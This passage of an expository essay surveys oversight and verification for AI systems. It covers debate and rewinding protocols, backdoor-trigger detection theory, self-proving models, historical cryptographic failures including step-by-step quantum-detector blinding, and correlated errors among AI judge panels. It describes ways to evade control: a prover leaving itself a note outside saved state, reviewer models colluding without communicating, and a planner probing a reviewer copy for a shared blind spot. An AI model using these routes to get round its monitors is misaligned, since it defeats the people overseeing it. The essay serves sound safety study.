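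The prover must fix its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. If it does this with a cryptographic hash of all the answers, the verifier's work is roughly 1/ε plus the time to read the input, but the guarantee holds only against bounded provers. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that is sound against unbounded provers. The verifier's work in that protocol includes a term ε·ℓ·D, where ℓ is the number of judgements and D is the depth of the computation. If ℓ is a million, ε is 1% and D is 100, that term is a million, while 1/ε is 100.

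A follow-up, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026), removed most of this difference by using the verifier's control of the prover's computer. The verifier saves the AI system's state after the system has worked out its answers, asks for one answer, then restores the saved state and asks for another. The system can't adapt its second answer to the first question because the restored state contains no record of that question. After a one-time preparation for each computation, the verifier's work is again roughly 1/ε plus the time to read the input and the output. The protocol uses no cryptography and is sound against unbounded provers.

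In a test with computations that used up to 67 million answers from a classifier of handwritten digits, the verifier checked a median of about 76 answers. The probability of accepting a false result was at most 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. Checking was faster than redoing the computation only when the computation used more than about seven million answers, and it took an eighth of the time for the largest one. These test cases were unusually easy to check. For 76 random checks to give an error of 2^−40, a false result must require lies about roughly 31% of the answers. If lies about 1% of the answers were enough, the same assurance would take about 2,800 checks.

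Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should rest on hardness assumptions while AI is putting them under growing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem that would follow from those results. Their own guarantee rests on a physical assumption, and it fails if the AI system can leave itself a note anywhere outside the saved state.

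| Method | Honest side | Cheating side | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unbounded | Unbounded | One debater is truthful |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial time | Unbounded | An argument that people could check in full |
| Prover-estimator debate, dishonest prover | Somewhat more computation than the prover | Bounded | A suitable estimator must be found |
| Prover-estimator debate, dishonest estimator | Can answer every subclaim | Unbounded | A stable argument |
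| Rewinding a single prover | Time proportional to the computation, up to logarithmic factors | Unbounded | A robust result, and no memory outside the saved state |

### Detecting a hidden trigger

An overseer with a complete copy of a system might still want to know whether it will misbehave on the input it has just received. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1, all drawn from a fixed class such as small circuits.

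1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* that gives the wrong answer at x* but differs from f with probability at most ε on a random input.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

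The defender sees the function's full description, and wins automatically in the second case if the attacker finds no valid f*. The trigger x* must be chosen at random after f. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had an exception at x* and remove it, and the defender could not distinguish removing an exception from adding one.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chances of winning depend almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's lowest achievable probability of error is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of 1/2. An unbounded defender therefore almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

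Two small classes show why. The first has eight equally likely inputs and allows any table of eight answers, so its VC dimension is 8. The attacker picks a random table and flips the answer at the trigger, which is one of the eight inputs. The altered table is just as random as the original, so the defender can only guess.

In the second class, the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 999, and each function outputs 1 at or above some cutoff and 0 below it. The VC dimension is 1, because no function in the class outputs 1 for a number and 0 for a larger one. Suppose the cutoff is 500 and ε is 1%, so the attacker may change at most ten outputs. To change the output at the trigger, the attacker must move the cutoff past it, which also changes every output in between. Only the 20 numbers from 490 to 509 are close enough, so the attacker succeeds for 2% of triggers. A defender who always answers "original"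 wins 99% of the time.

For a general class of functions, the defender can learn a replacement from random examples of the function it received and compare the two at the suspicious input. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains none of the altered answers, so the replacement behaves like f. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, samples of about 200,000 examples keep the probability of error to about 1.5%.

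### Why a bounded defender fails

The defender's learning step can take exponential time, but an unbounded defender can still run it and be almost certain of the right answer. For example, a class of circuits that each have a million-bit description has a VC dimension of at most a million. If the inputs are 256 bits long and the attacker changes the circuit's answer on only one input, ε is 2^−256, and an unbounded defender errs with probability below 10^−69. Christiano and colleagues proved that for polynomial-size circuits, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin flip as the input length grows.

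One assumption is that one-way functions exist, which lets f give answers that look random. The defender then can't predict the correct answer at the trigger, and so can't notice that f* gives a different one. The other assumption is that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists. This is a program that rewrites circuits so that, if two equally long circuits behave identically, no bounded observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. The obfuscator hides the exception in the code. A defender who had the secret key used to build f could find the trigger easily.

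More generally, researchers have proved under similar assumptions that hidden flaws in AI models can escape every efficient inspection.

These results depend on the same kind of hardness that protects Alice. If P = NP, the algorithm that exposed Alice's messages could also help a defender quickly find a small circuit that fits the examples, which is enough to detect the trigger.

For simpler classes, a bounded defender can still win. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. Take trees with at most 1,000 leaves, uniformly random inputs and ε = 2^−50. A random input reaches a leaf more than 20 bits deep with probability below 1,000/2^21, or about one in 2,000. At the trigger, the original tree f and the altered tree f* reach leaves with different answers. They also disagree on every other input that matches the trigger on all the bits that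 either tree read. To keep these inputs below 2^−50 of the total, the two trees must together read at least 50 bits. The original almost always reads at most 20, so the altered tree must read at least 30. The defender only has to count the bits read and reject the input if there are more than 20.

This defence uses how the answer was produced and doesn't need to learn a replacement. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences against deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops when they are missing. The analogy is imperfect because the input on which such a system misbehaves isn't chosen at random. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction. But trained networks can be hard to understand for other reasons. Overseers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they have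 access to the training data and process.

### Models that prove their answers

Developers can require a model to prove each answer instead of searching the model for flaws. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to satisfy a fixed verification program whose soundness people have proved. They tested this on finding greatest common divisors, a simple arithmetic task.

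Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, the model might answer 21 and supply the integers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both inputs and that −3·1,071 + 7·462 = 21. Any number that divides both inputs must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. If the model answered 7, no pair of integers would pass the check, because every sum of multiples of 1,071 and 462 is a multiple of 21. The verifier therefore rejects every wrong answer, even from a model with unlimited computing power.

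The guarantee for correct answers holds only on average over inputs. A model is β-self-proving if, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β. If the verifier accepts a false answer with probability at most s, such a model is correct at least β − s of the time. With β = 95% and s = 1%, that is 94%. A high test score gives the user a similar average, but a proof also lets the user check the particular answer. If the model fails to prove a correct answer, the user loses a useful answer but isn't misled.

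Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such models. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own conversations and learns from those the verifier accepts. Developers have since widely used methods related to the second to train language models on tasks with checkable answers. Using a checker in training doesn't by itself give users a proof with each later answer.

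Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train the verifier as well, for tasks where nobody can write a complete checking program. They tested their protocols on deciding whether two small graphs are the same apart from their labels and whether a program meets a description in ordinary language. In theory, their many-round protocols can handle the same problems as classical interactive proofs with one or two provers, while protocols with a single message from one prover can handle only problems in NP.

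A trained verifier may lack the soundness that these theorems assume. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, in an earlier single-message game, the stable outcomes of training are not always valid proof systems, nor the reverse. They therefore distinguish between training a verifier to be right on average and in the worst case. A safety guarantee requires worst-case correctness, but training can measure the worst case only on the examples it has, and a stronger prover may find others.

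*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models the verifier as a person who questions a language model and may wrongly accept or reject its answer, with a separate limit on each kind of error. Repeated questioning helps if each round has a good chance of catching a mistake. For example, if at most half of the false answers that reach any round survive it, at most one in 1,024 false answers will survive ten rounds.

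A verifier that doesn't understand the subject may have almost no chance of catching an error in any round. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questioned another without further training, and its verdicts were useful when accepted answers were correct more often than rejected ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the verdicts were close to chance because the verifier lacked the knowledge to judge the individual steps.

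## How can a guarantee that no computation can break still fail?

Extra computing power is useless against an unconditional proof while its conditions hold, so a capable attacker looks for a condition that is already false or makes one false.

### Pads that Moscow used twice

During the Second World War, Soviet clerks encrypted diplomatic and intelligence cables by replacing each word or phrase with a group of digits from a codebook, then adding digits from a one-time pad without carrying. If the Soviets had used every page of the pad only once, nobody could read the cables today. But *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) reports that they used some pages twice, probably under pressure as German armies approached Moscow.

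American codebreakers began work on the cables in February 1943, in a project now known as Venona. Richard Hallock, a specialist in ancient Assyria who was studying Soviet trade messages, discovered the reuse. It helped the analysts because subtracting one ciphertext from another removes a shared pad, just as XOR does for bits. Suppose two clerks use the same page, which begins 6618. One encrypts the code group 4271 as 0889, and the other encrypts 8305 as 4913. An analyst who subtracts the first cipher group from the second, digit by digit and without borrowing, gets 4134, which is also the difference between the two code groups.

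To use this, the analysts had to search thousands of cables for pairs that shared a pad. Statistics can reveal such pairs. If 5% of all code groups stand for a full stop, two messages have a full stop in the same place 0.25% of the time. If the messages share a pad, their cipher groups also match in those places, whereas four-digit groups enciphered with separate pads match in only 0.01% of places.

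Even a confirmed pair gave the analysts only differences between entries in a codebook they had never seen. Hatch notes that reuse alone did not guarantee they could recover a message, and they had to develop new statistical methods. According to the US National Security Agency's *VENONA An Overview*, they succeeded without supercomputers, captured pads or a stolen codebook.

The analysts decrypted 1.8% of the 1942 cables from the NKVD, the Soviet security service, 15% of those from 1943, 49% from 1944 and 1.5% from 1945, according to doc.surf's *Venona project*. The project continued until 1980. CIA's *Venona* counts about 2,900 released messages. They exposed Soviet spies, including some who had worked on atomic espionage, as Benson describes in *The Venona Story*.

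The clerks could not have noticed the mistake, because Moscow had distributed the duplicates so that no user would see both copies, and a duplicate page of random digits looks as random as any other. The security of their messages depended on a supplier whose work they could not check.

### Controlling quantum detectors with bright light

Quantum key distribution reveals an eavesdropper who measures photons and sends replacements, because some of the replacements give the receiver the wrong bit. This assumes that the receiver's detectors respond to single photons. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues tested two commercial systems, Clavis2 from ID Quantique and QPN 5505 from MagiQ Technologies, and showed that an eavesdropper can change how the detectors respond (*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, 2010).

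Both systems use avalanche photodiodes. When the voltage across such a detector is above a certain level, one photon sets off an avalanche of current, which the system records as a click. Below that level, the current is proportional to the light, and only a bright pulse causes a click. Eve can use this as follows:

1. She shines a steady laser into Bob's detectors. The extra current lowers the voltage across them until they no longer react to single photons. In Clavis2, less than a milliwatt blinded both detectors.
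2. She measures Alice's photons with a copy of Bob's equipment, choosing the upright or diagonal code at random.
3. For each result, she sends Bob a bright pulse in the same code, just strong enough to cause a click.
4. If Bob chose the same code as Eve, the whole pulse reaches one detector, which clicks. If he chose the other code, half the pulse reaches each detector and neither clicks.

Bob therefore never records the wrong bits that would have revealed Eve. He misses half of her pulses, but a normal fibre loses more photons than that. Alice and Bob then correct errors and compress the key in public, so Eve can repeat their steps and get the same key.

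This works perfectly only if a pulse strong enough to always trigger either detector is too weak to trigger any detector at half its power. In Clavis2, a pulse of 932 microwatts was enough to trigger either detector every time. Half of that is 466 microwatts, and neither detector ever clicked below 647 microwatts. The researchers demonstrated this control in the laboratory and described an eavesdropping device made of ordinary components, but they did not build it for these systems. A complete eavesdropper of this kind had already worked on an experimental 290-metre link.

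The voltage falls because of a resistor in the circuit, but removing the resistor from Clavis2 doesn't prevent blinding, because stronger light still blinds the detector by heating it. Another research group proposed settings that would prevent blinding. The attackers' *Reply to "Avoiding the Detector Blinding Attack on Quantum Cryptography"* (2010) argues that Eve can attack without blinding the detector, by timing her pulse to arrive just after the detector is sensitive to single photons. ID Quantique added countermeasures before the attack became public, and MagiQ said that it had discontinued the model.

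A more thorough repair changes what the proof assumes. In 2012 Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a protocol in which Alice and Bob both send photons to a station between them. The station announces only how pairs of photons compare, so the proof holds whatever detectors the station contains, even if it belongs to Eve. The proof still assumes that Alice's and Bob's light sources work as specified. Device-independent protocols, first demonstrated in 2022, drop that assumption too by testing for entanglement, but they still require that no secrets leak from the two laboratories.

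In 2020 the NSA advised against using quantum key distribution for national security systems unless its limitations were overcome. It argued that the actual security of a quantum key distribution system depends on its hardware and engineering, and that the method needs separate authentication and special equipment. The French, German, Dutch and Swedish security agencies took a similar position in January 2024. They saw only niche uses for the method and gave priority to post-quantum cryptography.

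### Can AI reviewers form an honest majority?

With an honest majority, a group can compute correctly without any hardness assumption. Developers now apply the same idea to groups of AI systems that check each other's work. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which some language models propose answers and others score them, and it assumes an honest majority in both groups.

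Suppose nine AI reviewers vote on whether a plan is safe. The vote is reliable only if at least five give the right verdict, whatever their intentions. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes an agent as Byzantine even if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because its ability is limited. The number t of corrupted reviewers must therefore include those that miss the danger as well as those that collude with the planner.

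Drexler thinks that designers can prevent the collusion. Many researchers had assumed that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act together against people. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that this depends on how people build and connect them. In his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, competing models draft and criticise plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and separate systems monitor the work. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

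| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Some colluders are enough | A single defector spoils the scheme |
| Similar training and goals | Different training and opposed goals |
| Free communication | A few controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others can't observe |
| Everyone knows the situation | Each system knows only what its task requires |

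Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. The arithmetic supports this claim if the reviewers decide independently. If each of 20 reviewers would join a conspiracy with probability 95%, and one refusal is enough to expose it, the conspiracy succeeds 36% of the time. With 100 reviewers, it succeeds 0.6% of the time.

Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that the reviewers would decide independently. If 20 systems much more intelligent than people would all gain by cooperating, they may find a way to do so that the designer did not foresee. They might not need to communicate, because a system that can predict how the others reason can cooperate on condition that they will too. People can't join such an agreement because they can't predict the AI systems well enough. If all the reviewers reach the same decision by the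 same reasoning, the conspiracy succeeds 95% of the time, however many reviewers there are.

In practice, it's also hard to keep large models ignorant of their situation, since they learn from much of the same text, and hard to isolate models that work over the internet. Drexler replies that designers can use narrower systems for many roles, and should treat several copies of a model as one source of information. He also suggests denying the systems a shared clock and rerunning saved copies to test how their answers change. These measures make collusion harder to coordinate, but they don't address cases where separate systems independently reach the same conclusion.

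### One flaw, n corrupted reviewers

Reviewers can approve the same dangerous plan without colluding if they share a blind spot, which controlled channels and separate clocks would not remove.

The theorems behind the thresholds of Byzantine fault tolerance hold for any t corrupted participants, whatever the cause, so they don't require failures to be independent. But designers need something like independence to argue that t will stay small. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that the thresholds are unsafe for language models because the models' failures are not independent.

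Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, a majority of nine approves about 0.09% of such plans, and a majority of 101 approves about one in 10^24. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and 1% of dangerous plans exploit a flaw that makes every copy approve them. Even if all the other errors are independent, a majority of nine copies approves 1.06% of dangerous plans, and a majority of 101 approves 1.00%.

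For any plan that exploits the flaw, t equals n, so the condition t < n/2 fails for every n, as would any other threshold below n. The 1% figure also depends on dangerous plans arriving at random. A planner with a copy of the reviewer can test variants in private, and would need about 100 attempts on average to find one that gets through.

Using several models helps only if they have different flaws. A group of five copies of model A and four of model B fails whenever A does. A group with three copies each of A, B and C withstands a flaw in any one model, but not a flaw that two of them share.

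### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, errors matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

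Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models, so someone choosing a panel by company name would have counted them as independent.

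Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models often agree just because both are right. Their score is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-choice questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right 81% of the time and make the same mistake 0.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 88% of the questions, their similarity is about 0.36. The full version of the score uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

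Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because the more similar models were often also more accurate, but the effect remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model approved 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

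In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. They could not establish why. Their multiple-choice tests may not represent the mistakes reviewers make about long plans.

Kohli translated correlation into a number of independent votes. If k reviewers' errors have average correlation ρ, then

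effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

As the number of reviewers k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so adding reviewers eventually makes almost no difference. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes and a limit of about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

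Those items were deliberately difficult to classify, and people disagreed on many of them. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. But human annotators faced the same ambiguity, and the corresponding figure for them was 5.79 votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three models, from different companies, each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Two judges that each err 8% of the time would both err in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, but in 4.8% of cases if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

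Two more studies compared panels with their best members. *SLMJury* (2026) used small language models to mark answers as right or wrong, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions.

| Study | Panel | Accuracy of majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, whether one sentence follows from another | 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, the same task with other texts | 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
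| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 93.3% | About 93% |
| *SLMJury* | Best group of 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Panels can gain independence by including weaker models. Hossain and colleagues found that leading and open-weight models shared few errors. A mixed panel of 11 had 3.83 effective votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

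For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model in the panel was right. A plan review could use this by letting any one reviewer veto a plan, but false alarms would then block many safe plans. If nine reviewers each wrongly objected to 10% of safe plans, independently of one another, they would block 61% of them. A veto therefore needs a reason that somebody else can check.

Low measured correlation doesn't prove independence either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in part of the panel, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. Rare flaws may not appear in the measurements. If a hidden trigger makes every reviewer fail on one input in a million, a test on 1,000 random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including such an input.

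### Can a superintelligence do what is provably impossible?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want people to rely on mathematical proof instead of trusting AI systems or their reviewers. They argue that however intelligent a system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They propose software that carries a proof that it meets a formal specification, and hardware that runs only such software. AI systems would write the programs and find the proofs, while people would keep control of the specifications. A simple, reliable program can check a proof even if nobody trusts the system that found it.

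Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design program would reject any design without a proof of safety, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would run without one. They expected AI to become good enough at proving theorems to supply these proofs, and the computer-checked proofs of 2026 support that forecast.

Their claim about impossibility is logically correct, and it applies equally to one-time pads and quantum keys. But the security proof assumed a different detector from the one in Clavis2, where Eve did something the proof had ruled out. A proof that an action is impossible within a model limits an attacker only if the model includes everything the attacker can do.

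Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, bases his critique on this difference between a model and the world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check covered errors in the program, but not the landing or a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Since about half of all Mars missions have failed, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

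Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same detail would take about a billion terabytes. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the request for such a proof to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

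Tegmark and Omohundro described synthesisers that demand a proof of safety, so the criticism applies to their broadest claims. Other proposals are more modest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a family of approaches that combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. In reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe points out that the specification may allow a small probability of harm, so these approaches do not depend on a failure rate of zero. A commenter on Dickson's article adds that one could prove a synthesiser unable to make certain listed pathogens, and that this proof would not require simulating a body.

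The narrower proof is more realistic, but it guarantees less because it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

An inaccurate model can also be useful if it errs on the safe side. Suppose a robot arm can reach two metres. An engineer can assume it might strike any point within three metres and fence off that area without predicting the arm's movements. Computer scientists call such a model a sound over-approximation because it includes everything the real system can do and possibly more. A proof that the arm cannot hit anyone outside the fence then applies to the real arm, provided that it never reaches beyond three metres.

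This works less well for people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the programme, discusses AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model in which a reader might do anything after reading a message would be sound, but no message could be proved safe. Excluding some reactions would allow more proofs, but a persuasive system might produce the excluded reactions.

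Allowing for probabilities doesn't remove this difficulty. If a proof limits the probability of harm to ε within the model, and the model fails to cover the real situation with probability δ, then the probability of harm is at most

ε + δ

With ε at one in a billion and δ at 1%, the total is just over 1%, and a smaller ε hardly changes it. A capable planner can also increase δ by looking for situations that the model gets wrong. For example, Eve used bright light because the usual model of Bob's detectors was accurate only for weak light.

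The two sides come closest to agreeing about software. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of proving that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to develop verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. A commenter who doubts much of the programme also thinks AI could help make software more secure. A login program is already a symbolic system, so a proof can cover all of its code. The proof does not cover an employee who gives the attacker a password, because those credentials are valid.
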